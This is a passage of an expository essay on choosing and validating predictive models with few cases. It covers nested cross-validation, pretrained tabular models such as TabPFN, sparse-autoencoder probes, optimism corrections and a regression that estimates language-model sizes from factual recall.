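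Reporting the best of 15,160 scores would have made the error estimate too low, so Cantrell and colleagues used nested cross-validation, citing Cawley and Talbot. They had five outer folds and five inner ones, and ranked the features afresh in every training part. Their measure of accuracy was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the training average)

A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, and one that does only as well as always predicting the average has an R² of 0. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than the average.

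The median R² over the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and R² was zero or lower for 31% of them. The candidates included a model that always predicts the average, which would have scored about zero, but the search rarely picked it because another model usually had a slightly positive score on the inner folds. That model then usually did no better on the outer folds than predicting the average.

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winning pipeline with a one-feature regression, which used the feature with the strongest linear association with the outcome in the training families. The winning pipeline's R² was higher by a median of only 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. The one-feature regression did better than the winning pipeline on 31% of all outcomes, even though it was one of the candidates. Cantrell and colleagues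 attribute this to the difficulty of selection, since the pipeline that does best on the inner folds does not always do best on the outer folds.

| Outcome at age 15 | R², winning pipeline | R², one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Height, measured | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Number of other biological children in the household | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Body mass index percentile, measured | 0.51 | 0.53 |
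| Waist measurement | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The study supports the claim that on about two thousand noisy cases, thousands of additional models improved predictions very little, and searching through them sometimes made predictions worse. It doesn't show that fewer features predict better, because the one-feature regression was slightly worse on the median outcome. The regression was simple and left almost nothing to tune, and the study's design can't separate the effects of these two advantages. Its one feature was chosen from more than 15,000, so it is less parsimonious than a regression on a feature fixed in advance.

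The winning pipelines also used no more than 50 features, fewer than the size of the survey might suggest, because keeping up to 100 had not substantially improved predictions in trials on about 50 outcomes. The comparison is therefore between one feature and a few dozen. The differences are probably small mainly because the signal is weak, since models can't differ much in accuracy if none can explain more than a few percent of the variation.

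One step in the study supports dropping features. Within each outer training set, Cantrell and colleagues discarded every feature on which fewer than ten families differed from the most common value, because they had found that such features tended to make predictions worse by creating spurious correlations. This rule doesn't use the outcome, so it doesn't favour features that correlate with the outcome by chance, as a search guided by the outcome does.

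For five outcomes that both studies covered, the new scores were close to those of the best Challenge entries, but slightly lower on four. Cantrell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Challenge had somewhat more families for training, and because its organisers chose the winners on the same held-out families used to report the scores, which makes winning scores too high on average.

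### One feature, two features, many features

The winning pipeline was both accurate and far ahead of the one-feature regression for two outcomes, both measures of the child's height at age 15. For height as measured by an interviewer, the best single feature was the child's sex, which gave an R² of 0.33, while the winning pipeline reached 0.62.

Cantrell and colleagues then added one feature by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9. The regression on sex and earlier height had an R² of 0.62, the same as the winning pipeline. For self-reported height, R² was 0.31 with sex alone, 0.58 with both features and 0.61 for the winning pipeline. Adding earlier height, an obvious predictor, closed nearly all of the gap between the one-feature regression and the pipeline.

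They chose this feature after noticing the gap and tested it on the same families. This is a form of selection, but earlier height is such an obvious predictor of later height that the choice can hardly have lowered the error estimate much. Here a simple model did as well as a complex one because someone already knew which two features to use, whereas the automatic procedure had to search for useful ones.

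Nobody tried hand-picked features on the other outcomes, so the example doesn't show that two well-chosen features would match the winning pipeline on all of them. The gap of 0.18 for the number of other children in the household has no such explanation yet. Cantrell and colleagues say that conclusions about how much a complex method adds depend heavily on the simple method it is compared with.

### Why a simple model often comes close

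Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect when many different models predict about equally well on the same dataset. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that noise produces this effect. Noisy outcomes make a model's score vary more from sample to sample, which makes overfitting easier. An analyst who notices the overfitting turns to simpler types of model, and a larger share of these models perform nearly as well as the best of them.

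A credit-scoring company released a set of credit records with 23 features for a competition on explaining complex models. Over ten test folds, seven methods classified between 69.7% and 73.8% of borrowers correctly. Logistic regression classified 73.1% correctly, boosted decision trees 72.3% and an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, with standard deviations of about two percentage points. A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%.

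By this argument, a good simple model often exists, but a search may not find it. On 50 records, many poor simple models will also score well by chance. The argument concerns models that perform equally well, so it supports choosing the simple one because it is easier to check and use, not because it is more accurate.

Too few studies compare simple and complex methods. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) cites a survey of 229 software-engineering papers on large language models, only 5% of which also tested a simpler approach. In the paper's own experiments, simple methods with a few dozen labelled examples reached over 90% of the best reported results on more than 100 tasks, though the aim was to find a good option rather than to predict an outcome.

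### Models trained before the data arrive

The pipelines in the survey study all learned from scratch on about two thousand families. A pretrained tabular model has already learned from other tables how features and outcomes tend to be related, and it needs no tuning for each new dataset. The best-known family of these models is TabPFN. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the company that develops the models, describes how one is made.

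The developers first write a program that generates artificial tables. For each table, the program draws a number of rows and columns and a random diagram of causes and effects. It gives every variable some noise and computes each effect from its causes with randomly chosen functions. It then picks one variable as the outcome and others as the features. The developers hide the outcomes of some rows and train a neural network to predict them from the rest of the table. TabPFN-3 was trained on more than eight trillion tokens (units of input) of this artificial data.

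To use the finished network, the ward's staff would enter the 50 past patients with their stays, together with the new patient's features. The network returns a prediction in a single pass, and none of its parameters change. The calculation approximates a Bayesian average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the table of past patients, φ is a process that could have generated it, and p(φ | D) is the probability of that process given the table. The network averages over the possible processes instead of picking the one that fits best. By contrast, the ARD classifiers that did worse than simpler ones on most of the thirteen public datasets used only the set of feature scales with the best score.

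When TabPFN-3 predicts a category, its last step is a weighted average of the past cases' recorded classes:

predicted probabilities = Σ αᵢyᵢ

The weights αᵢ add up to one, and yᵢ marks the class of past case i. The network gives more weight to past cases that it represents as similar to the new one. The result resembles kernel ridge regression, but the similarity measure comes from pretraining and the whole table, so nobody has to tune scales on the 50 outcomes.

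TabPFN-3.5, the September 2026 version, has about 220 million parameters. That count is a poor guide to how closely the predictions follow the ward's 50 stays, because none of the parameters adapt to those stays.

### Results on small datasets

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares predictors on the 36 smallest datasets in TabArena, a public benchmark. These datasets have 500 to 10,000 training rows each. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, where a higher number means winning more comparisons.

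| Predictor | Elo with default settings | Elo after tuning and averaging several versions |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1796 | |
| TabPFN-3 | 1611 | |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1212 | 1455 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1158 | 1372 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1305 | 1349 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1157 | 1311 |

TabPFN-3.5 led the best tuned conventional model by 341 points, which corresponds to winning about 88% of comparisons. The conventional model took roughly 3,800 seconds to fit per 1,000 training rows, while TabPFN-3.5 took about two. Two other pretrained systems scored slightly higher than TabPFN-3.5 on these datasets. A version of TabPFN-3.5 that spends more computation on each prediction scored 1824, and TabFM+, a system built on a Google model, scored 1806.

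A dataset with 500 rows is ten times the size of the ward's. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) included smaller datasets. It compared 11 models on 142 datasets, the smallest of which had between 100 and 1,000 training rows. Pretrained models did best on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Tuned conventional models did best on datasets with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where a model must predict for a hospital or country that is absent from the training cases. By September, the pretrained model TabPFN-3.5 had matched the best conventional models on grouped data with no more than 100,000 rows.

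van Leeuwen and van Erp, in *When Data Is Scarce*, restricted their tests to fewer than 500 cases, using subsamples of the TabArena datasets. Pretrained networks predicted better than traditional regression and tree-based methods, both for categories and for numbers. In lending, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports comparisons on two tasks, predicting whether borrowers default and how much of a loan the lender loses. On each task CatBoost beat TabPFN-3 on a single dataset, and both of those were large, with 307,511 and 58,862 records. Dataset size goes along with other differences between lenders' records, so the pattern is only suggestive.

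Gene-activity data, on which classifiers using two or three genes once seemed almost perfect, are a harder test because they have far more features than samples. Prior Labs ran TabPFN-3 on six datasets, mostly from biomedicine, with 102 to 322 samples and 1,117 to 22,215 features. It had the best average score when it combined 32 predictions, each based on at most 200 features. Together these subsets cover at most 6,400 features, so the model didn't use most of the features in the widest dataset. On small datasets it draws the subsets without using the outcomes, which limits the number of features in each prediction without a search that could fit noise.

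These networks don't need to be large to work on such data. López-García, Bote-Curiel and Gimeno-Blanes (2026), in *TabOmics*, trained a network with 7.3 million parameters, about one thirtieth as many as TabPFN-3.5, entirely on artificial tables. It beat TabPFN-3.5 on 32 of 46 classification tasks with many features and few samples. Its average probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.943.

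### Prior knowledge or the absence of tuning?

Pretrained models could outperform conventional ones because of their prior knowledge or because they don't need tuning. Prior knowledge seems the more likely reason, since conventional models with default settings also skip the tuning and had the lowest ratings. Tuning and averaging raised the rating of every conventional model, by 44 to 243 points.

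Tuning did have a drawback on the smallest datasets. To avoid overtuning on those with fewer than 500 training rows, Purucker and colleagues scored the settings by five-fold cross-validation repeated five times. When they instead used a single round of eight-fold cross-validation, which is a noisier criterion, the models predicted worse on the test cases.

van Leeuwen and van Erp measured the value of the prior knowledge more directly. On artificial data, they gave an ordinary statistical model the correct form and then added increasingly accurate information about its coefficients, to see how much it needed to match the pretrained networks. The networks remained competitive even against models with strong and well-calibrated information.

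The ward's regression shows why such information helps more than choosing features. Suppose the 20 features are standardised and uncorrelated, and each true coefficient is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the standard error of an estimated coefficient, about 0.42 days. Keeping all 20 features adds 20σ² to the expected total squared error, whatever the true coefficients are. Dropping all 20 adds the same amount on average, because the true coefficients are typically as large as the errors in estimating them.

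Selecting features doesn't help either. If a coefficient's estimate is z, its true value is on average z/2, so keeping the estimate and replacing it with zero are both off by z/2 on average, in opposite directions. Any rule that keeps the features above a threshold therefore also adds 20σ², whatever the threshold. Halving every estimated coefficient adds only 10σ². With σ = 3 days, the expected true error per patient is 12.6 squared days for keeping all the features, dropping them all or selecting some, and 10.8 for halving.

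Halving the estimated coefficients is right only if the assumption about the true coefficients is right. If all 20 features were useless, halving would add 5σ² to the error, while dropping them would add nothing. If every true coefficient were three standard errors from zero, halving would add 50σ² and keeping all 20 features unshrunk would add 20σ². A model pretrained on varied artificial tables learns how much to shrink in many different situations, including ones far more complicated than this regression. Regularisation by prior knowledge therefore explains most of the pretrained models' advantage, and the absence of tuning adds something when there are only a few hundred cases.

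The developers still do a good deal of selection, but they use other datasets for it. After earlier benchmarks exposed weaknesses on wide tables and grouped data, Prior Labs adjusted its artificial tables towards those types. Choosing a design by its results on dozens of datasets leaves less room for chance than choosing it on one, and the ward's 50 records play no part in the choice.

These benchmarks did not fully test few-feature models, though. The conventional competitors were mostly tree-based models and neural networks, and none was a regression on two features picked by a doctor. Purucker and colleagues also left out datasets with fewer than 100 training rows, which would exclude the ward's data. Cantrell and colleagues note that it is an open question whether pretrained models would do better than the pipelines in the childhood survey.

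### Thousands of features and twelve monthly returns

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), by Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou, makes a more extreme case for complexity. They forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 standard predictors, such as valuation ratios and interest rates. They turned these into as many as 12,000 features and fitted a ridge regression to windows of data as short as 12 months. Forecasts made with more features led to better trading results in later months, and the best models had far more features than observations.

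Each pair of new features is the sine and cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors. The weights do not depend on the returns, so the method does not search through features. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou also proved that, with suitable shrinkage, adding features can keep improving the forecasts even after the features outnumber the observations, an effect related to double descent. Their theory assumes that returns depend on a very large number of features and that any model includes only some of them.

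Stefan Nagel replied in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) by working out what the forecast becomes. A ridge regression's forecast is always a weighted sum of the returns in its training window:

forecast(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the return in month i, and the weight wᵢ(x) depends on how similar the predictors in that month were to today's predictors x. As the number of random features grows, the similarity between two months approaches

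exp(−γ²‖x − x′‖²/2)

where γ is a fixed scale. This is the RBF kernel with one shared scale. The 12,000 coefficients thus reduce to a rule for weighting 12 numbers.

Valuation ratios and interest rates change slowly, so within a 12-month window the months most similar to the present are usually the most recent ones. With a heavy ridge penalty, each month's weight is roughly proportional to its similarity. If similarity falls by 10% with each month of distance, the latest month counts about 3.2 times as much as the oldest. The forecast is therefore high after recent gains and low after recent losses, so trading on it is a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, all the past months are less similar to the present, and the strategy takes smaller positions.

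Nagel argued that this strategy would have made money over the historical period whether or not the regression had learned anything from its 12 observations. He tested this on artificial returns that tended to reverse, so that gains followed losses. A method that learns from its training window should have switched to betting on reversals, but the regression with random features produced the same momentum strategy as before and did badly.

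If Nagel is right, the forecasts succeeded historically because the regularisation built in a fixed rule that happened to suit the US stock market, not because of complexity or the lack of tuning. His argument does not refute the theorem, and it is weaker for long training windows, in which the most similar months need not be the most recent. But it removes the most striking evidence, that thousands of coefficients can extract a signal from a dozen observations.

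TabPFN also predicts from a few past cases with a rule fixed beforehand, but there is less reason to suspect luck because its rule has done well on many unrelated datasets. The stock market has only one history, so a rule that suited it by luck would look the same as one that found a real pattern.

### Probes that read a language model

AI researchers have directly tested whether using a few meaningful features helps when labelled cases are scarce. As a language model processes a text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. With thousands of activations as inputs and only 50 labelled texts, a probe can easily overfit.

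A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry represents one recognisable concept. A sparse probe picks the few entries that differ most between the two classes and fits a classifier only to those. If the concepts are the right ones, parsimony should be especially useful here, because the classifier uses few features and each has a clear meaning.

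In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues expected sparse probes to help most in difficult conditions and tested four, including scarce data. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The baselines included logistic regression on all the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks.

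Sparse probes beat the baselines on some datasets, but with 113 datasets and several methods, any method will win somewhere by chance. Suppose an old and a new method are equally good, and their test scores on each dataset differ only by noise with a standard deviation of two points. Picking the higher test score on each dataset would then make the new method appear to add 0.8 points on average.

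Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this error by comparing two toolkits, one with only the baselines and one that also contained the sparse probes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score from each toolkit and compared the two methods' test scores. Adding methods can never lower the best validation score, but it can lower the test score if a new method gets the best validation score by luck. The larger toolkit did not consistently improve test scores, either with scarce data or in the other three conditions.

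Regularisation is the most likely explanation. Logistic regression with a penalty on its coefficients already limits overfitting while using all the activations, so restricting the probe to a few features did little more to prevent it. The sparse probe also uses the scarce labels to pick its few features from a very long list, as the gene classifiers did. And because a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, its features may lack some of the information a probe needs.

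## How to select a model and report its error

In the probe comparison, the researchers chose each method on one set of cases and scored it on another. The ward has only 50 records, too few to set some aside for testing. Ten test patients would give a very rough score and leave only 40 for selecting and training the model. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem by using each patient for testing in one round and for training in the others.

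### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Suppose the staff want to choose among 100 configurations, made up of 20 limits on the number of features and five penalty strengths.

1. Shuffle the 50 patients into five outer groups of ten.
2. Set one outer group aside and divide the other 40 patients into five inner groups of eight.
3. For each configuration, fit a model to four inner groups and measure its error on the fifth, until each inner group has been left out once. Repeat every step that learns from the data inside each fit, including scaling, filling in missing values and choosing features.
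4. Take the configuration with the lowest average inner error, refit it to all 40 patients, and predict the ten who were set aside.
5. Do the same for the other four outer groups. The average error over the 50 held-out predictions is the figure to report.
6. To get the model for use on new patients, run the inner search once more on all 50 patients and fit the winning configuration to all of them.

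Steps 1 to 5 require 5 × 5 × 100 = 2,500 fits plus five refits, for a total of 2,505. Baygin and colleagues give the general count as Kₒ(Kᵢ|Λ| + 1), for Kₒ outer groups, Kᵢ inner groups and |Λ| configurations. Step 6 adds 501 fits. These fits take little time for a linear regression, but a neural network that trains for an hour would need more than three months for the error estimate alone.

The five outer rounds may pick five different configurations, and the final model may match none of them. The reported figure is therefore the error of the whole procedure (searching these 100 configurations, then fitting the best-scoring one) when trained on 40 patients. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, define the target of a benchmark in the same way. Tuning is part of the procedure, so the procedure's error includes any harm from tuning to noisy scores.

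The error estimate from nested cross-validation can be trusted only if researchers don't use it to choose a model. If they run nested cross-validation for a regression, a decision tree and a neural network and then report the lowest of the three errors, they are using the outer loop to select a model, and the reported error will tend to be too low. Nesting adds little if one model is fixed in advance and a large untouched test set exists.

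### What nesting does not fix

Removing the optimism from an error estimate does not make it precise. If the ward's classifier gets 20% of 50 held-out patients wrong, an ordinary 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 9% to 31%, even if the 50 predictions are independent. Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) simulated laboratories that each collect their own sample from the same two populations in *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?* With 20 cases and a true accuracy of about 90%, some laboratories would report more than 95% and others about 85%. The spread between folds is a poor guide to this uncertainty, because the models in different folds share most of their training cases.

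Gorriz and colleagues propose a more cautious test. They add a worst-case margin from statistical learning theory to the cross-validation error and conclude that a classifier does better than chance only if the total is below 50%. This prevents false discoveries but will miss real ones in small samples. With a margin of 35 points, the illustrative figure given earlier for two features and 50 patients, the cross-validation error would have to be below 15%.

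Nesting also can't fix a split that puts one person's records in both the training and test data. If the 50 records came from 30 people, some of them admitted twice, each person's records would have to stay in one group in both loops. Baygin and colleagues point out that repeating a faulty split many times can give a very stable estimate of the wrong quantity, such as how well the model predicts for patients whose other records were in its training data. A claim about other hospitals requires holding out whole hospitals, and no split of records from a single winter can show how well a rule will predict in summer.

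The type of inner split can also bias the choice of model. As explained earlier, leaving out one patient at a time can make a model look worse than it is. This affects heavily penalised models most, because their predictions stay close to the training average. Austin and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores can therefore favour weaker penalties, which leave a model freer to fit noise. On 49 public datasets, their correction raised the median probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one from 0.74 to 0.81. Splitting patients into groups with exactly the same share of long stays also avoids the problem.

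### Cheaper corrections

Three methods estimate the optimism of the lowest score without an outer loop. Ryan and Robert Tibshirani published the simplest in 2009. (McLatchie and Vehtari describe it as a bootstrap method, but it needs only the fold errors from ordinary cross-validation.) Suppose the staff compare two configurations and get these errors, in squared days:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
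|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 8 | 10 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 9.0 |
| Configuration B | 11 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 10.0 |
| Lower of the two | 8 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7.8 |

Configuration A has the lowest average error across the folds, 9.0. Picking the best configuration separately in each fold would have given an average of 7.8. The difference, 1.2, estimates how much 9.0 understates the error, so the staff add it and report 10.2.

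This correction exaggerates the optimism because it chooses within single folds, whose scores are much noisier than the average of all folds. If all configurations are equally good and their scores are independent and normal, the correction is on average √K − 1 times the true optimism, where K is the number of folds. That is 1.2 times with five folds, 2.2 with ten, and about six with leave-one-out on 50 patients. The method is therefore reasonable for five-fold cross-validation but unusable for leave-one-out.

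Ioannis Tsamardinos and colleagues proposed a bootstrap correction in 2018. The staff run ordinary cross-validation once and store the held-out predictions in a table with a row for each patient and a column for each configuration. They draw 50 rows at random with replacement, pick the configuration with the lowest error on those rows, and measure its error on the patients who were not drawn, about 18 on average. They repeat this several hundred times and average the errors. They don't refit any models, so the ward needs 501 fits, including the final model, instead of 3,006.

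Each draw uses different patients to choose the configuration and to score it, so the lucky matches mostly drop out. Tsamardinos and colleagues report less bias and less variance than with nested cross-validation or the Tibshirani correction. But the method corrects only for choices that appear in the table. If the staff had picked their features using all 50 patients beforehand, every column would already look too good, and resampling the rows would not reveal it.

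The third correction uses order statistics. McLatchie and Vehtari calculate the lead that the best of K equally good models should have by chance, and use it in a stopping rule for forward search. At each step, the rule compares the best new model's gain with this chance lead, which is 1.96 standard deviations of the scores for 20 candidate features. It leaves larger gains unchanged and subtracts one and a half times the chance lead from smaller ones, which makes them negative. The rule then selects the model size where the sum of the corrected gains is highest.

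In simulations with 100 features, the corrected curve peaked close to the number of features beyond which adding more stopped helping on new data. With only 100 cases, the correction still underestimated the optimism. On four real datasets with many features, it was too strong on one and too weak for small models on some others. Models of the size it chose still predicted better than those at the peak of the uncorrected scores, and the search could stop sooner. Finding the uncorrected peak took about 900 model fits on two of the datasets.

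The method's reliability check, which looks for extreme values among the scores, needs at least ten candidates. If the check fails, McLatchie and Vehtari advise going back to nested cross-validation or the bootstrap. For the ward, which has fewer than three patients per feature, the bootstrap correction is the better of the options that need little compute. Nested cross-validation on a linear regression is also fast enough to use.

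### Repeating the splits

A different shuffle of the 50 patients would give a different error estimate. The staff can reduce this noise by repeating the whole cross-validation with new shuffles and averaging the results. Eve and colleagues measured the resulting increase in precision as a sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score.

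With 1,000 training cases and 200 random splits, each holding out a fifth of the data, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression and for a method that averages many randomised trees, about 10 for a small neural network, and about 15 for ridge regression on randomly generated features. On real images and texts, the gain reached about 11 after only 20 splits.

Where the gain levels off depends on how similar the errors are from one split to the next. Let ω be the correlation between the errors that two models from different splits make on the same test cases, multiplied by the share of cases held out. Eve and colleagues derive the approximation

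gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

for K splits. Ridge regression hardly changes from one training set to another, so the correlation is nearly 1 and ω is nearly 0.2. The formula then gives 4.2 after 20 splits, close to the measured 4.1, and can never exceed 5. That ceiling corresponds to testing on every case in the dataset. A neural network makes different mistakes each time it is trained, so averaging over splits also smooths out the quirks of individual fits. With a correlation of one third, the ceiling is 15. In the simulations, the gains for the two unstable methods flattened only after about 100 splits.

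The staff can estimate ω after three to five splits and stop if it is high. The estimate is a useful but rough guide. Across single runs in simulations, its value after three splits had a correlation of −0.65 with the logarithm of the eventual gain. It needs more than about 20 labelled cases, so 50 patients are enough. In simulations with 5 to 100 labels, the gain was still growing at 20 splits for every method, though it was smaller with the fewest labels.

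Retraining a network from a different random starting point on the same split is a poor substitute for using a new split, since the test set still contains the same patients. Using more splits can also change which method looks better. In one comparison of two language models trained to rate reviews, one model usually scored higher on a single split but sometimes failed badly, so its average was lower. Using twenty splits gave the correct order of the averages in 56% of runs, compared with 24% for a single split.

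Repeating cross-validation with different random splits does not correct the downward bias in the lowest error estimate, because every split uses the same data, with the same chance patterns. In model selection, repetition is mainly useful for reducing the noise that random splitting adds to the inner cross-validation score.

### The one-standard-error rule

Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced the best-known rule for preferring a simpler model in their 1984 book on decision trees.

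1. For each model size, average the fold errors and compute their standard error, which is the standard deviation of the fold errors divided by the square root of the number of folds.
2. Find the size with the lowest average error and add its standard error to get a limit.
3. Choose the smallest model whose average error does not exceed the limit.

The one-standard-error rule favors the smaller model because scores within a standard error of one another are hard to tell apart, and a smaller model is easier to use. Yuchen Chen and Yuhong Yang tested the rule in 2021, mainly with the lasso. It usually identified the features that mattered better than choosing the model with the lowest error did, because that model tends to keep too many features. But the rule often predicted worse. They also found that the standard error used in the rule can be off by 50 to 100% in either direction.

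The rule can make predictions worse, as the ward example shows. With noise of 3 days, a good model's squared errors average about 9 squared days, and the standard error of that average over 50 patients is about 1.8. Suppose a feature changes the stay by 1.2 days per standard deviation. Leaving it out adds 1.44 squared days to the true error, while including it in a small model adds about 0.2. Including the feature therefore lowers the error by about 1.2, which is below the limit of 1.8, so the rule will typically drop it even though its coefficient is nearly three standard errors from zero.

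One problem is that the rule uses the standard error of one model's score. Two models tested on the same patients make similar errors, so the difference between their scores is less noisy. For this feature, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1, and a rule based on it would be much less likely to drop the feature. Even that rule can be too strict. McLatchie and Vehtari found that stopping when the difference is within two standard errors of zero ends the search too early if many features each help a little. In their tests on four real datasets, a two-standard-error version of the original rule chose the smallest models of all the methods, and these predicted worse than the models chosen with the order-statistic correction.

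For a choice between only two models, they give nearly the opposite advice. They score each model by summing the log probabilities it assigns to the left-out outcomes. If two nested models differ by less than four on this score, they suggest taking the larger one, provided its coefficients have sensible priors that shrink weak effects. So the one-standard-error rule suits a ward that wants a short checklist or pays for each measurement. A ward that cares only about prediction does better to keep the larger model and shrink its coefficients.

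### Selecting with less noise

The staff can also make part of the choice without using the data. If doctors rank the features before anyone looks at the stays, the search compares 21 nested models instead of a million subsets and, as calculated earlier, keeps fewer than one useless feature on average.

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010, keeps the features that are chosen consistently. The staff draw many random halves of the data, run the same selection method on each half, and keep the features that appear in at least, say, 90% of the halves. Under some assumptions, the expected number of useless features kept is at most

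q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where q is the average number of features chosen in each half, π the required share and p the number of candidates. If each half of the ward's records yields about three features out of 20, the limit is about 0.6.

The method is closer to an ordinary threshold than it looks. If the features are uncorrelated and each half keeps those with coefficients more than 1.41 standard errors from zero, a feature needs a coefficient about 3.3 standard errors from zero in the full data to pass in 90% of the halves. The chance of keeping any of 20 useless features is only about 2%. But the feature that adds half a day per standard deviation is kept less than 2% of the time, and the one that adds 1.2 days only about a third of the time. Because the halves all come from the same 50 patients, a strong enough chance association will also appear in most of them. When features are closely correlated,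 such as two readings of pulse, some halves can keep one and some the other, so that neither reaches 90%.

For models with many continuous settings, such as the classifiers with one scale per feature, Cawley and Talbot proposed in 2007 to penalise the criterion itself:

score(θ) = g(θ; D) + ζ Ω(θ)

Here g is the usual cross-validation score of the settings θ, Ω grows as the settings become more extreme, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. They averaged over the possible values of ζ analytically instead of tuning it too. The penalty clearly helped on thirteen benchmark datasets.

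Early stopping also limits the search, by ending it before tuning goes past the best point, as tuning did on the four-cloud problem. But the true error is unknown in a real search, and finding the turning point with a second validation set would use cases that the ward doesn't have. A practical way to stop early is to set a small limit, such as 20 configurations, before starting.

### Averaging instead of choosing

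For very small samples, Cawley and Talbot preferred to avoid selection altogether. A fully Bayesian analysis averages the predictions over all settings, weighted by how plausible each setting is given the data, much as the pretrained tabular models average over possible processes. Selection uses only the prediction from the single best setting. When several settings score about equally well, that choice is mostly luck, and small changes in the data can switch it, while the average changes only gradually.

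In the earlier example, halving all the coefficients added half as much error as keeping or dropping features did. Halving them is the same as averaging the predictions of the full model and the model with no features, with equal weights.

Once the staff have a list of finished models, they can set the weights from the cross-validated scores. If two models differ by one on the logarithmic score, simple weights are 73% and 27%. If they differ by four, the weights are 98% and 2%, and averaging is practically the same as choosing the better model. McLatchie and Vehtari link their threshold of four to such weights. They also mention stacking, which picks the weights that give the combination the best leave-one-out score. Stacking involves some fitting to the same 50 patients again, though setting a few weights leaves much less room for it than choosing among a million subsets.

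Averaging has two drawbacks. The result depends on the prior plausibility given to each setting, especially when data are scarce, and the ward has to keep collecting all 20 measurements. If the ward wants a shorter list, McLatchie and Vehtari recommend projection where the mathematics allows it. The staff first fit one large model with strongly shrinking priors, then look for a small model that reproduces the large model's predictions instead of the recorded stays. These predictions leave out some of the noise in the recorded stays, so the search has less noise to fit. On the four real datasets, projection chose small models consistently from fold to fold. The staff still have to estimate the final short model's error with an outer loop that repeats both stages.

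### Checking an estimator of language-model size

The same checks apply to a one-feature regression that drew wide attention in 2026. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many parameters (adjustable numbers) their language models have. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimates the number from how many obscure facts a model can state correctly, reasoning that a fact that can't be worked out has to be stored.

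Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, of which 1,311 remained after removing ambiguous ones. A model's accuracy A is the average of its scores on the seven tiers. For 93 entries from open-weight models, whose size N is public, Li fitted the line

A = 0.159 log₁₀(N) + 0.242

with N in billions of parameters. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Turning the equation around gives a size for any model from its accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

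To check the method, Li left out each of the 93 entries in turn, refitted the line to the other 92, and predicted the size of the one left out. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 either way, which for GPT-5.5 means 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

This is a fair test of the line's two coefficients, and 93 cases are plenty to fit them. But leave-one-out repeats only the last step, fitting the line, and Li used the same models to help make several earlier choices.

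The 93 models are what remained after Li excluded those that refused to answer extremely often or whose later training had degraded their results. Another analysis in the paper covers 100 open-weight models of known size, which suggests that about seven were excluded. The exclusions matter for the intended use because many closed models also refuse often. The estimate for Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more refusals and not to a smaller model. Li calculated the interval without the open models that had the most extreme form of this problem, so it is probably too narrow for models that refuse often.

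Li also used models to sort the questions into tiers, assigning each question to the smallest of six landmark models that answers it. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong. Five of the six landmarks are among the 93 calibration models. Holding one of them out removes it from the regression but not from the choice of questions, much as the early gene studies held out a tissue sample after using it to choose the genes. Li notes this circularity and reports that R² falls only from 0.910 to 0.907 under leave-one-out. That small drop doesn't show that the circularity is harmless, since every fold used the same questions. The circularity should affect the five landmarks most.

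Scoring was another choice. A wrong answer can cost points, and tier scores below zero can be raised to zero, or floored. Li compared the options on the same 93 models:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Tier scores floored at zero | R² | 90% interval, factor either way | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes no difference | 0.910 | 3.2 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.936 | 2.6 | 4.1 trillion |
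| 0.25 | No | 0.931 | 2.7 | 3.0 trillion |
| 1 | Yes | 0.934 | 2.7 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | No | 0.830 | 5.4 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | No | 0.723 | 9.9 | 1.0 trillion |

Li chose no penalty, citing parsimony, because it leaves no setting to adjust. Several alternatives fit better, so this choice did not make the reported R² or interval look too good. The median error of 1.48 ties for the lowest among the options, but most of the others are close.

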